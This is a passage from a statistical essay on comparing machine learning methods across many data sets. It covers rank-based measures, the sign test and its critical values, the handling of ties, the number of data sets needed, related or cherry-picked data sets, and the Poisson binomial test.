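ROCKET leads in the first pool, ties in the next two and trails in the last. The gaps are all too small to take seriously, but a ranked list still has to put one of the two methods first, and which one depends on the other methods in the pool.

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues recommend publishing the full matrix of pairwise comparisons, with wins, ties and losses in each cell. Adding a method leaves the existing cells unchanged. By default they sort the rows by average accuracy, which makes the order independent of the pool but assumes that accuracies on different data sets are comparable. Ranks were supposed to avoid that assumption. For unrelated data sets, sorting the matrix by expected rank and stating the size of the pool seems the better compromise. Lacoste and colleagues print the pool size next to each expected rank in *Agnostic Bayesian Learning of Ensembles*,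 as in "2.43 /4". This helps because 2.43 is slightly better than the middle of a pool of four but would be excellent in a pool of forty.

### Cycles

Winning frequencies have a problem of their own, which is that they don't always produce an order. Suppose three methods have these results on three data sets:

| Data set | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
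| 3 | C | A | B |

A beats B on data sets 1 and 3, B beats C on 1 and 2, and C beats A on 2 and 3. So for every method there is another that is "better" than it, winning on two of the three data sets. All three expected ranks are 1 + 1/3 + 2/3 = 2.

A cycle like this can arise without any noise if the methods suit different kinds of data. In that case no method is best in general, and the useful finding is which method suits which data. With few data sets, chance can also produce cycles among methods that are about equally good. Expected rank reduces each method to a single number, so it always gives an order, apart from ties. In a larger pool of methods, this can hide a cycle in the middle of the table. Demšar's four methods have no cycle, and both measures put them in the same order.

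### Estimating who comes first on the next data set

Expected rank and winning frequency both give credit for beating a weak rival. Someone who will run several methods and keep the best may only care about each method's chance of coming first. Painsky argues that estimating this chance by the share of data sets on which the method came first wastes information, because a method that often comes second is more likely to win in future than one that usually comes tenth.

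Painsky's estimate of a method's probability of winning the next data set is a weighted sum of its shares of first places, second places and so on:

p = w₁ × (share of first places) + w₂ × (share of second places) + w₃ × (share of third places).

The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. Since exactly one method takes each place, the estimates for all the methods also add up to 1. Setting w₁ = 1 gives each method's share of first places.

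To choose the weights, Painsky removes one data set, computes the estimates from the others, and records the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the estimates gave to the method that won on the removed data set. After repeating this for every data set, Painsky picks the weights with the lowest average loss, requiring that a better place never have a lower weight than a worse one. Using more than three places made little difference.

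In Painsky's example of three algorithms on five data sets, the first algorithm has one first place and four second places, and the others have two first places each, so the shares of first places are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. With weights of 0.48, 0.33 and 0.19, which Painsky's procedure selected in one of the real comparisons below, the estimates become 0.36, 0.31 and 0.33, so the algorithm with the fewest first places now has the highest estimate. That may be reasonable with only five data sets, but it assumes that second places predict future wins. The weighting would mislead if a method reliably came second but almost never won. Painsky discusses this worst case and considers it improbable in practice.

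Painsky tested the idea on three published comparisons by estimating the probabilities on some of the data sets and computing the loss on the rest:

| Comparison | Share of first places | Painsky's weights | Borda count | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabZilla, 36 data sets, 19 algorithms | 1.86 | 1.78 | 1.91 | 1.97 |
| Fernández-Delgado and colleagues, 121 data sets, 51 algorithms | 3.34 | 3.32 | 3.46 | 3.51 |
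| Shmuel and colleagues, 111 data sets, 20 models | 2.45 | 2.42 | 2.59 | 2.72 |

The p-values for the improvement over first-place shares were 0.0075, 0.07 and 0.01. The gains are small. On TabZilla, the geometric mean of the probability given to the actual winner rose from 15.6 to 16.9 percent. The benefit should also shrink as the number of data sets grows, because first-place shares become reliable on their own and Painsky's weights approach them.

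In TabZilla, CatBoost and XGBoost, two programs of the same kind, came first equally often, so each had an estimated probability of 0.267 of winning from first places alone. But XGBoost came second 16 times and CatBoost only 5 times. Painsky's estimates, which use the full rankings, did separate them (0.278 for XGBoost and 0.245 for CatBoost).

The Borda count's poor results are weaker evidence about expected rank than they seem. On complete rankings, the Borda count and average rank must order the methods the same way, but in the other two comparisons Painsky's Borda count and average rank ordered them differently. This is probably because the Borda counts used only the top places, which were all that the TabZilla results contained. Also, neither the Borda count nor the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each method a single strength that determines its chances against any rival, is designed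 to predict first places in particular.

The probability of coming first also depends on the pool, in some ways more than expected rank does. Adding a near-copy of the best method splits its first places between the two. Painsky advises leaving out algorithms that are not serious contenders because they add noise to the rankings, and for this reason used only one implementation of each algorithm from the second comparison.

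### What current benchmarks use

Public machine learning benchmarks now often have dozens of entries, and most of those discussed here use some form of pairwise wins. The forecasting benchmark fev-bench reports the average win rate, which Shchur and colleagues describe as the probability that a model has a lower error than a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen task, with ties counted as half-wins. They added the skill score partly because the average win rate depends on which models are in the pool. They also publish the pairwise win rates, which equal ρ. *WhatIf-Bench* adopted the average win rate and its tie rule.

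TabArena uses Elo as its main measure because, according to Tschalzev and colleagues, every data set then has equal influence and the scale of the error metric does not matter. Average rank has both properties too. What Elo adds is a way to read a gap between two entries as odds:

probability that i beats j = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of j − rating of i)/400)).

A lead of 100 Elo points means an expected win rate of 64 percent. This is a prediction from the fitted ratings, and the observed winning frequency of a particular pair can differ. If every method meets every other on the same data sets, ratings fitted to all the results together put the methods in the same order as their average ranks. In the results that Erickson and colleagues published at TabArena's launch, the top 25 entries are in the same order by Elo and by average rank.

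Like average rank, Elo depends on the pool, but it is easier to misread because it looks absolute. *Thinking in Depth* (2026), a paper on a pretrained model for tables, compares four versions of its model on TabArena's classification data and gets ratings of 1115.6, 1093.1, 969.0 and 822.3. Here 1000 is the average of the four versions, whereas on the TabArena leaderboard it is the performance of a random forest (a collection of randomised decision trees) with default settings. The paper warns against comparing the two sets of ratings. *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) deals with the problem by using the same 68 reference entries for all its reported Elo results.

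Pairwise wins also reward consistency, so the launch table included measures that favour methods that do very well on some data sets. RealMLP, a neural network, had the best average rank, 8.5, but came first on only one of the 51 data sets. TabPFNv2, a pretrained model, came first on 11 but had an average rank of 14.9. Both were tuned and ensembled. The *harmonic mean rank* is the inverse of the average of 1/rank, so a first place counts for much more than the difference between tenth and twentieth. By this measure TabPFNv2 led with 3.1, against 4.9 for RealMLP. Erickson and colleagues included it because a method that is sometimes very good and sometimes very bad is more likely to be useful in combination with others than one that is always mediocre.

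On Demšar's 14 data sets, the harmonic mean rank is 1.54 for C4.5+m+cf and 1.69 for C4.5+m. This gap is wider than the one between their average ranks because C4.5+m+cf came first outright on six data sets and C4.5+m on four.

In June 2026 the leaderboard still listed the harmonic mean rank but no longer had a column for first places. Tschalzev and colleagues count first places only after a significance test on each data set, because otherwise a negligible difference in error can decide which method comes first.

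TabPFNv2's poor average rank is also due to missing results. The version in the launch table could only handle data sets with up to 10,000 training examples, 500 columns and 10 classes, and 33 of the 51 data sets met these limits. For the other 18, Erickson and colleagues used the errors of the default random forest. On the 33 data sets it could handle, TabPFNv2 beat the other models by a wide margin. Shchur and colleagues likewise replace failed runs with the errors of a simple seasonal forecast. Some such rule is necessary because ranking requires a result from every method, but it means that an average rank can reflect both a method's accuracy and the range of data sets it can handle. The fairest presentation gives both the filled-in ranking and the ranking on the data sets that all the methods could handle.

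Repeated splits raise a similar issue. TabArena divides each small data set into training and test parts in 30 different ways and each larger one in 9, for a total of 816 splits. This means 17 of the 51 data sets must account for 510 of the splits. If every split counted equally, that third of the data sets would have more than 60 percent of the influence. *Thinking in Depth* therefore averages the ranks within each data set first, then weights all data sets equally.

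But Erickson and colleagues average the errors over splits before ranking the methods, which can give a different order from ranking on each split and then averaging the ranks. Suppose A's errors on three splits of a data set are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.40, and B's are 0.12, 0.12 and 0.20. A wins two splits out of three, so its average rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67. But B has the lower mean error, 0.147 against 0.200, so averaging the errors first puts B ahead. Averaging the errors first fits the definition of a win used here, in which each data set produces one result. A single bad split can decide that result, but averaging within a data set at least keeps the errors on one scale.

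## The sign test on wins and losses

The sign test takes one result per data set and uses only the numbers of wins and losses. Its null hypothesis is that each method is equally likely to win on any data set. The sign test matches the definition of "better" used so far more closely than the t-test or the Wilcoxon test does.

Suppose method A wins w of n data sets, w is more than half of n, and there are no ties. If the null hypothesis holds, all 2ⁿ sequences of wins and losses are equally likely. The number of sequences with exactly i wins is C(n, i), the number of ways to choose i items out of n. The one-sided p-value is the share of sequences with w wins or more:

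one-sided p = [C(n, w) + C(n, w + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ.

The two-sided p-value is twice that.

In Demšar's results, C4.5 with tuned m beat C4.5 with m set to zero on 10 data sets, lost on 2 and tied on 2. Without the ties, 12 data sets remain. Of the 4,096 possible sequences of wins and losses, 66 have ten wins, 12 have eleven and 1 has twelve. These 79 sequences give a one-sided p-value of 0.019 and a two-sided one of 0.039.

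openMetaAnalysis' *Vote Counting with the Binomial Test and Wilson Confidence Interval Calculator* gives a medical example with the same counts. Ten of 12 studies favoured midwife-led care on satisfaction, with P = 0.039 and a 95 percent confidence interval of 55 to 95 percent for the share of studies in favour. The same interval applies to how often C4.5+m wins on data sets where the two versions differ. C4.5+m could therefore plausibly win on anywhere from slightly more than half of such data sets to nearly all of them, a range the p-value alone doesn't show.

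### What to do with ties

Demšar splits the ties evenly between the two methods, ignoring one if there is an odd number. C4.5+m then has 11 wins on 14 data sets. Of the 16,384 possible sequences, 470 have at least that many wins, so the two-sided p-value is 0.057. Whether this result is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05 therefore depends on how the two ties are treated.

Demšar splits ties evenly between the two methods because, he argues, a tie supports the null hypothesis and should count as evidence for it. This seems right in an extreme case. Suppose methods A and B tie on 988 of 1,000 data sets, and A wins 10 of the others and loses 2. If we discard the ties, p is 0.039, but if we split them, A has 504 wins out of 1,000 and p is about 0.8.

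The argument for discarding ties is that the binomial formula assumes every data set could have gone either way. Splitting two ties among 14 data sets gives each method one guaranteed win. Only the other 12 results can vary, but the formula treats all 14 as coin flips, so it overestimates how much the count varies by chance. A method then needs 12 wins out of 14 for significance, which means winning 11 of the 12 data sets without ties. Twelve fair coin flips split 11 to 1 or more unevenly only 0.6 percent of the time, far below the 5 percent the researcher was prepared to accept. If we discard the ties, 10 wins out of 12 are enough, and the false positive rate is 3.9 percent.

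In the extreme case, the 10 wins and 2 losses are still fair evidence that A tends to win where the methods differ. The 988 ties show that the methods rarely differ, so A's lead is small, but they are not evidence that the lead is due to chance. It is better to discard ties when computing the p-value and to report the wins, losses and ties beside it, for example 10 wins, 2 losses and 2 ties. The winning frequency can still count a tie as half a win.

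Because ties have this much influence, rounding matters too. Both methods have a printed AUC of 0.583 on the lung cancer data. If a later decimal had separated them, the count would have been either 11 to 2 (p = 0.022) or 10 to 3 (p = 0.092). Demšar seems to have ranked the unrounded scores, so this tie is probably real, but someone working from another paper's printed table usually can't tell whether a tie is real.

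### Critical numbers of wins

Demšar's table of critical values gives the smallest number of wins that counts as significant for each number of data sets from 5 to 25. The entry for 14 data sets at the 0.05 level is 11, so he reports C4.5+m's lead as significant. But the exact p-value for 11 of 14 is 0.057.

The discrepancy arises because the table follows the normal approximation, which replaces the binomial distribution with a bell curve that has mean n/2 and standard deviation √n/2. With this curve, a result is significant if

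w ≥ n/2 + 1.96 × √n/2.

For 14 data sets, the right-hand side is 10.67, which rounds up to 11. Rounding up the formula's result gives 18 of the table's 21 entries at the 0.05 level. The entries for 13 and 18 data sets are one win lower than the rounded value, and the entry for 24 is one win higher.

The formula is too lenient because wins are whole numbers and the bell curve is continuous. On a continuous scale, "11 wins" covers 10.5 to 11.5, so the tail should begin at 10.5 instead of 11. Adding half a win to the right-hand side corrects this. The corrected formula agrees with the exact test for every size from 5 to 25 except 17, where it requires one win too many.

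This table compares Demšar's entries with the exact ones:

| Data sets, without ties | Wins in Demšar's table | Exact two-sided p | Wins needed for p ≤ 0.05 | Exact two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.063 | impossible | – |
| 6 | 6 | 0.031 | 6 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.070 | 8 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.021 | 9 | 0.021 |
| 12 | 10 | 0.039 | 10 | 0.039 |
| 14 | 11 | 0.057 | 12 | 0.013 |
| 16 | 12 | 0.077 | 13 | 0.021 |
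| 18 | 13 | 0.096 | 14 | 0.031 |
| 20 | 15 | 0.041 | 15 | 0.041 |
| 22 | 16 | 0.052 | 17 | 0.017 |
| 25 | 18 | 0.043 | 18 | 0.043 |

Demšar's entries are one win too low for 8, 11, 13, 14, 16, 18, 19, 21 and 22 data sets. There should be no entry for 5 data sets, because even five wins out of five have a two-sided p-value of 0.063. The other 11 entries are correct. Some published results reported as significant at the 0.05 level may therefore have p-values as high as 0.096. Readers can check these results with the binomial formula in a spreadsheet.

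The exact test requires 9 wins on 10 data sets, 21 on 30, 33 on 50 and 61 on 100. Demšar's remark that the sign test will not reject the null hypothesis unless one method almost always beats the other is therefore true of ten data sets but not of a hundred.

### How weak the test is

Demšar compared the sign test with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, the paired t-test, and a paired t-test on relative differences. He ran seven learning methods, mostly decision trees and simple probabilistic classifiers, on 40 data sets from the UCI repository and measured their accuracy with ten-fold cross-validation. For each pair of methods, he drew ten of the 40 data sets at random, applied the four tests, and repeated this 1,000 times.

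A researcher who develops a method usually has certain kinds of problem in mind and tests on data sets of that kind. To imitate this, Demšar tilted the draws towards one of the two methods. The chance of drawing data set i was proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−k·dᵢ)),

where dᵢ is the difference in accuracy between the methods on that data set and k sets the strength of the tilt. With k = 0, every data set is equally likely. With k = 15, a data set on which the favoured method leads by 0.05 is about 2.1 times as likely to be drawn as one on which it trails by 0.05. Demšar points out that choosing data sets like this in a real comparison would be cheating.

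The Wilcoxon test gave much lower p-values than the t-tests and rejected the null hypothesis more often in almost all cases. The two t-tests performed similarly, though the one on relative differences was slightly weaker. The sign test was much weaker than the other three. Demšar concludes that the sign test is "too weak to be generally useful" and recommends the Wilcoxon test, unless there are many data sets or some reason to expect normally distributed differences.

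Demšar's experiment measures how often each test rejects the null hypothesis, which is not quite the same as how often it is right. As Demšar notes, the tests compare the methods in different respects, so there is no single correct answer to score them against. Using ten data sets also puts the sign test at a disadvantage. Its two-sided p-value is 0.021 for 9 wins and 0.109 for 8, with no possible value in between, so at a threshold of 0.05 its actual false positive rate is 2.1 percent. The Wilcoxon test has many more possible outcomes, and its actual rate is 4.9 percent. This explains part of the gap between the tests in Demšar's experiment, but the sign test would still be weaker without it because it ignores the size of the differences.

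In return, the sign test needs very few assumptions. Scores on different data sets need not be comparable, and the differences between the two methods' scores need not be normally or symmetrically distributed. Demšar's only condition is that the data sets are independent.

The sign test can sometimes detect a lead that the Wilcoxon test misses. Suppose A wins 15 of 20 data sets by small margins and loses the other 5 by large ones. The sign test gives p = 0.041 in favour of A. For the Wilcoxon test, A's wins have ranks 1 to 15, which add up to 120, and its losses have ranks 16 to 20, which add up to 90. With 20 data sets, the smaller sum would have to be 52 or less to be significant, so this result is far from significant. A does win more often, but that doesn't settle whether anyone should prefer it.

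### How many data sets are needed

Before running a comparison, a researcher can work out how many data sets the sign test needs to detect a lead of a given size. For a two-sided threshold of 0.05 and a power of 80 percent, the normal approximation gives

n ≈ [ (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(q(1 − q))) / (q − 0.5) ]²,

where q is the true winning frequency. The 1.96 comes from the threshold and the 0.84 from the required power. The last two columns of this table give the chance that the exact test detects the lead with 14 data sets, as in Demšar's example, and with 51, as in TabArena.

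| True winning frequency | Data sets for 80% power | Power with 14 | Power with 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 194 | 4% | 30% |
| 0.7 | 47 | 16% | 84% |
| 0.8 | 20 | 45% | over 99% |

Because wins are whole numbers, the exact test needs a few more data sets than the formula gives: about 200 for the first row and 49 for the second.

A method that wins on 60 percent of tasks may well be worth using, but few collections of data sets are large enough for the sign test to confirm such a lead. Small collections also give inconsistent results. If one method's true win rate over another is 0.8 and two research groups each compare them on their own 14 data sets, the groups will disagree about significance roughly half the time.

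Couronné, Probst and Boulesteix (2018), in *Random forest versus logistic regression*, did this kind of planning for the paired t-test, treating data sets as the sample, as a medical trial treats patients. They calculated that 32 data sets are enough to detect an average difference of 0.05 in accuracy when the differences have a standard deviation of 0.1, and that a difference of 0.02 requires 197. If the differences are normally distributed, an average lead of 0.05 with this standard deviation corresponds to a winning frequency of 0.69, for which the sign test needs about 52 data sets. So when the t-test's assumptions hold, the sign test needs about 60 percent more data sets than the t-test.

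Their own comparison used 243 data sets, far more than either requirement. Random forest had higher accuracy than logistic regression, a standard statistical model, on 69 percent of them. That is about 168 wins, which gives a sign test p-value of less than one in ten million.

In *OmniTabBench*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on a benchmark of 3,030 tabular data sets, then repeatedly drew random subsets of different sizes and ranked the models on each. TabPFN, a pretrained neural network, had the best average rank. But on subsets of fewer than 50 data sets, the order changed drastically from one draw to the next, and sometimes a tree-based model or an ordinary neural network ranked first.

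### Data sets from the same source

All these calculations treat each data set as a separate coin flip. If two data sets come from the same source, whatever helped A win on one will probably help it on the other, so the second win adds little evidence.

In the worst case, 14 data sets are seven sources that each appear twice, with the same winner both times. A result of 12 wins out of 14 is then only 6 out of 7, and its p-value is 0.125 instead of the 0.013 that the formula gives for 14 independent data sets. In less extreme cases, n data sets in groups of m count as about n / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones, where r is the correlation between wins in the same group. For example, 60 data sets in groups of three with a correlation of 0.5 count as 30.

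Related data sets are common in public archives. When Erickson and colleagues built TabArena, they pooled the data sets from 13 earlier benchmarks, which had 1,053 different names, and removed 254 as alternative versions of other data sets. Most of those came from the PMLB benchmark, including 118 physics formulas called the Feynman equations and 62 variations on a family of artificial functions by Friedman. These 180 made up 40 percent of the 450 names from PMLB, so a method could get 40 percent of the wins on that benchmark just by fitting smooth formulas well.

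Other relationships were harder to spot because some data sets came from a series of competitions whose organisers had given them meaningless names. Most of these were reduced versions of other data sets. Erickson and colleagues also removed different data sets that represented the same task from the same source, such as the software data sets kc1, kc2 and kc3. At least 16 data sets were images of handwritten digits or letters. After applying all their criteria, including size, licensing and data quality, they had 51 data sets left.

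Jiang and colleagues removed duplicates automatically. They gave each data set a fingerprint made from its sorted column names, its numbers of rows and columns, and the distribution of the values to be predicted, and treated data sets with identical fingerprints as copies. This removed nearly a quarter of the data sets, reducing the total from 5,012 to 3,847. The method only detects exact copies, so a version with some rows removed or a different column to predict would stay in the benchmark.

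*ScoringBench* compares names instead, after removing numbers and punctuation. It treats two data sets as duplicates if their names match, one name contains the other, the names are at least 85 percent similar, or they appear on a list of known aliases. This catches "housing" and "california housing", but it would also match Demšar's "breast cancer" and "breast cancer wisconsin", which are different tasks. C4.5 has an AUC of 0.599 on the first and 0.954 on the second. A strict filter is still safer, because wrongly removing a data set slightly reduces the test's power, whereas keeping a duplicate makes the p-value too small.

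Overlap between benchmarks causes a related problem. *MulTaBench* (2026), a benchmark for tables that include text or images, drew on four earlier text-and-table benchmarks and found that they shared many data sets. All four included one about wine reviews, and two of them shared at least seven others, including ramen ratings and salaries in Vancouver. If a method leads on both of those two benchmarks, the results rest partly on the same data, so the second is weaker confirmation than it appears.

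A reader can often spot related data sets from their names, such as a numbered series or "monthly" and "yearly" versions of one name. Another sign is a group of data sets on which the same method always wins by similar margins. The simplest remedy is to average the results within each source, decide one winner per source, and repeat the test. If the lead remains significant, the relationships don't matter much; otherwise, the evidence came from a few sources with many data sets each.

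### Data sets chosen after seeing the results

The sign test also assumes that nobody looked at the results before deciding which data sets to include. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018) shows what happens otherwise, using an extract from a fictional paper about FQT, a new way to measure the distance between two time series. A table in the extract compares FQT with ordinary Euclidean distance on 20 classification data sets, and FQT has the lower error on every one. The sign test gives this result a p-value of about two in a million.

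The numbers were real, but FQT stands for "first quarter truncation", a method that deletes the first 25 percent of each time series and then uses Euclidean distance. Of the 85 data sets then in the archive, FQT reduced the error rate by at least one percentage point on 19 and lost or drew on the other 66. The losses were also generally larger than the wins.

The fictional authors only had to leave out the data sets that didn't suit them, but much milder selection can also change the verdict. Suppose A beats B on 12 of 20 data sets, which gives p = 0.50. If the researcher then finds reasons to exclude four of A's eight losses, perhaps because the data sets are small or contain errors, the score is 12 to 4 and p = 0.077. With one more loss excluded, it is 12 to 3 and p = 0.035. Each reason may be good, but the researcher would not have looked for it if A had won on that data set.

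Trying several collections and reporting the best has a similar effect. Gagné's lecture slides, *Configuration de modèles et expérimentations*, use an example by Jensen and Cohen in which financial advisers must predict whether the stock market will rise or fall, and pass if they are right on at least 11 days out of 14. Someone who guesses has a 2.9 percent chance of passing, which is the one-sided p-value for 11 wins on 14 data sets. The chance that at least one guesser passes is 25 percent among 10 guessers and 58 percent among 30. The same applies to a researcher who tries 10 or 30 separate collections of 14 data sets and publishes the most favourable one.

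In forecasting, small selections are normal. Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, report that papers typically use three to six data sets. They ran 13 forecasting models on a collection of common benchmarks and checked how good each model could be made to look with a suitable choice of data sets:

| Data sets chosen | Models that could rank first | Models that could rank in the top three |
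|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% | 92% |
| 4 | 46% | 77% |
| 6 | – | 77% |

Informer, a neural network that ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the data set, could be presented as the best model on as many as five data sets. These figures are based on the most favourable selection of data sets for each model, so they show how misleading a selection could be, not how often researchers make such selections. They may even understate the problem, because some of the data sets are related. The collection's summary table has 14 entries from only about eight sources, since several entries are monthly, quarterly and yearly versions of the same source.

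Readers can't easily prove that data sets were selected to favor a method. Dau and colleagues quote papers that used 22, 11 or 48 data sets from their archive without explaining the choice, but stress that they are not accusing anyone. The researchers may have had harmless reasons, but a reader can't know this. The warning signs are a subset of a standard archive with no stated rule, a missing data set that fits the stated rule, and a sweep of wins by a method that does worse on the rest of the archive. For several years the archive's maintainers gave access only to people who informally promised to test on everything. They accept a subset when researchers justify it, and praise a paper whose researchers chose 17 data sets with relatively few cases because their algorithm was slow.

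Couronné and colleagues believe that researchers occasionally remove data sets after seeing disappointing results, mostly without meaning to cheat. They call this "fishing for datasets" and say it should be prohibited. They chose the data sets for their own study by fixed rules, keeping only two-class problems with no missing values and no more features than examples, and excluding obviously simulated or duplicated data. They also dropped 30 data sets on which the computation failed or took too long.

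Fixed rules for choosing data sets prevent fishing for a favorable result, but they still influence the result. In the same study, random forest did comparatively poorly on data sets with fewer than five features and beat logistic regression on those with more. Requiring at least five features would have produced a larger lead, and including only very simple tables might have produced none. In the benchmark by Jiang and colleagues, the data sets on which TabPFN did best had about 2,800 rows on average, compared with 6,100 for tree-based models and 8,300 for other neural networks. A rule about size can therefore change which kind of model wins. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) describes a body of research showing that even modest changes to the set of tasks can produce different winners when many models compete.

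Inclusion rules are legitimate if the researcher fixes them in advance and limits the claim to data sets that satisfy them. The rules then define the context, in the sense used earlier. A rule that depends on the results of the methods being compared is riskier. Jiang and colleagues kept a data set only if at least one of four models scored between 0.1 and 0.9 on it, to remove tasks that were too easy or impossible, and all four models were also in the comparison. This filter depends on how high the scores are, not on which model wins, so it is much less harmful than dropping losses. But it could still favour one model, for instance one that is particularly good at nearly solved problems.

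### Why not to count only significant wins

Some researchers first run a significance test on each data set and count only the wins that pass, reasoning that some wins are due to chance and should not count. Demšar found this practice in 4 to 16 percent of the relevant conference papers each year, while at most 9 percent counted all wins and losses.

Demšar replies with a thought experiment. Suppose A beats B on each of 1,000 data sets, but the difference is never significant. Someone who counts only significant wins would record a score of 0 to 0. Chance could explain any one of A's wins but not all of them, because if the two methods were equally good, the probability of A winning every time would be less than one in 10³⁰⁰.

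A non-significant win is weak evidence, but many such wins for the same method add up. Counting only significant wins discards this evidence and applies an arbitrary cut-off, so that a win with p = 0.049 counts in full and one with p = 0.051 doesn't count at all. Demšar concludes that this makes the comparison less reliable.

Counting only significant wins can also reverse the result. Whether a win is significant depends heavily on the number of test examples, which has nothing to do with which method is better. Suppose A beats B by two percentage points of accuracy on five data sets with 20,000 test examples each, and B beats A by two points on 15 data sets with 200 test examples each. Two points are 400 examples on a large data set but only 4 on a small one, so all of A's wins are significant and none of B's are. A leads 5 to 0 if only significant wins count, but B leads 15 to 5 if every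 win counts, and the sign test on all 20 data sets gives p = 0.041.

Medical researchers reached the same conclusion about vote counting, their term for combining clinical studies by counting results. McKenzie and Brennan (2024), in *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, a chapter of the Cochrane handbook for reviews of medical evidence, call vote counting based on statistical significance unacceptable. Nikolakopoulos (2021) explains that this is because power varies between studies, and notes that the handbook's suggested alternative is to count the effects in each direction, if necessary with a sign test.

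The worry behind the practice is still reasonable, since some wins are much less certain than others. It is better to keep every win and weight it by its certainty, as the Poisson binomial test does.

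## The Poisson binomial test

Suppose a researcher compares methods A and B on two data sets with 10,000 test examples each. On the first, A misclassifies 1,200 examples and B 1,201. On the second, A misclassifies 1,200 and B 2,200. The sign test counts these as two equal wins for A, although a different sample of test examples could easily reverse the first result and would almost never reverse the second.

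Counting only significant wins would ignore the first result. In 2012, Lacoste and colleagues proposed an intermediate approach that computes, for each data set, the probability that A's predictor has the lower true error. This probability is close to 1 on the second data set and barely above one half on the first. The number of wins is then uncertain and follows the *Poisson binomial distribution*.

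The test counts each win according to how certain it is rather than how large it is. A lead of a tenth of a percentage point on a million test examples can count almost in full, while a lead of five points on 40 examples counts for much less. Because a probability means the same thing on every data set, the test needs no common scale for the errors, an advantage it shares with the sign test.

### The probability of a win on one data set

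Researchers usually test both predictors on the same examples, so the predictors' errors tend to coincide. A blurred image or a wrong label can cause errors in both. Lacoste and colleagues designed their test to account for this dependence, and Williams gives an easy-to-follow version of the argument.

Each test example falls into one of four groups: both predictors are right, both are wrong, only A is wrong, or only B is wrong. The true shares of these groups are unknown, so the calculation starts from a *Dirichlet distribution*, a probability distribution over sets of shares that add up to 1. Examples that both predictors get right or both get wrong affect the two error rates equally, so only the disagreements affect the comparison.

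Let a be the number of examples that only A gets wrong, and b the number that only B gets wrong. If the prior gives all four groups a parameter of 1, which is a common neutral choice, A's share of the disagreements has a Beta(a + 1, b + 1) distribution after the test. (The beta distribution is the two-group version of the Dirichlet.) A is better if that share is below one half, so

p = Pr( Beta(a + 1, b + 1) < 1/2 ).

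This equals the probability of getting at least a + 1 heads in a + b + 1 tosses of a fair coin, which a spreadsheet can compute.

In the next table, A always misclassifies 80 of 1,000 test examples and B always misclassifies 90. Only the overlap between their errors changes.

| Both wrong | Only A wrong | Only B wrong | Probability that A is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 73 | 83 | 0.79 |
| 70 | 10 | 20 | 0.96 |
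| 80 | 0 | 10 | over 0.99 |

The first row is roughly what two predictors with unrelated errors would produce. Its probability is also what we would get by treating the two error rates as coming from separate test sets. The same ten-example lead becomes more convincing as the errors overlap more.

In the example with 10,000 test examples, suppose the two predictors share 900 errors on each data set. The disagreements are 300 against 301 on the first, which gives p = 0.52 (a tie gives exactly 0.5), and 300 against 1,300 on the second, where p is practically 1.

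The prior matters when the predictors disagree on few examples. If they disagree on a single example and A is right, p is 0.75, which seems generous. With a prior parameter of 5 instead of 1, p would be 0.62. The choice of prior makes little difference on most data sets of reasonable size.

Williams writes that Lacoste and colleagues in effect compute this probability and call A the better predictor on a data set if it exceeds one half. With a neutral prior, that happens exactly when A makes fewer errors, so on a single data set the result is the same as from counting errors. The benefit comes from using p itself in the comparison across data sets instead of rounding it to a win or a loss.

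The probability p accounts only for randomness in the test examples, not in the training examples. This is enough here because the definition of "better" already treats a lucky training set as part of what varies from one draw to the next.

The four groups only work if each answer is either right or wrong. For regression and other losses, Williams describes a Bayesian t-test on the differences in loss. With N test examples, an average difference of m in A's favour and a standard deviation of s, p is the probability that a t-distributed variable with N − 1 degrees of freedom falls below m√N/s. For example, an average difference of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 1 on 400 examples gives p = 0.84. The test assumes that the differences are roughly normal, which matters less for an average over hundreds of examples than for one over 14 data sets.

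Another way to estimate p is the *bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws a sample of test examples, with replacement, as large as the test set. The estimate is the share of samples on which A has the lower average loss. Lacoste and colleagues used the bootstrap in 2014 for a related purpose, estimating how likely each of several hundred predictors was to be the best and weighting them accordingly in an ensemble. It did about as well as a Dirichlet model. Their multi-data-set test gave a probability of 0.524 that the ensembles built with the Dirichlet model were better.

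### From probabilities to a number of wins

The test then combines the probabilities p₁, p₂, … from all the data sets. If every p were one half, the number of wins would follow the ordinary binomial distribution, as in the sign test. When the probabilities differ, we can build up the distribution one data set at a time.

Write P_j(k) for the probability that A is really better on exactly k of the first j data sets. There are two ways to reach k wins after data set j: either A had k − 1 wins before it and won on it, or A already had k wins and lost on it. So

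P_j(k) = p_j × P_{j−1}(k − 1) + (1 − p_j) × P_{j−1}(k),

starting from P₀(0) = 1, since A has no wins before the first data set. This requires the data sets to be independent, as the sign test does.

Suppose the probabilities on three data sets are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4:

| After | 0 wins | 1 win | 2 wins | 3 wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No data sets | 1 | – | – | – |
| Data set 1 (p = 0.9) | 0.1 | 0.9 | – | – |
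| Data set 2 (p = 0.6) | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.54 | – |
| Data set 3 (p = 0.4) | 0.024 | 0.268 | 0.492 | 0.216 |

The 0.492 in the last row is 0.4 × 0.42 + 0.6 × 0.54. The expected number of wins is 1.9, the sum of the probabilities.

Corani and Benavoli write the same distribution as a sum over every set of data sets that A could have won. With 50 data sets there are about 10¹⁵ such sets, so they simulate the distribution instead. They describe exact methods as harder to implement, but the recursion is exact and needs only about 1,300 small updates for 50 data sets.

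### A majority of these data sets, or a lead in general

The last row of the table gives a probability of 0.492 + 0.216 = 0.708 that A is better on at least two of the three data sets.

But the sign test and the definition of "better" are about the whole context, not only the data sets at hand. For that we need the probability that the true winning frequency q is above one half. With a flat prior, if we knew that A had won on k of three data sets, the posterior for q would be Beta(k + 1, 4 − k). The probability that q is above one half would be 0.0625 for no wins, 0.3125 for one, 0.6875 for two and 0.9375 for three. Weighting these by the probabilities of each number of wins gives

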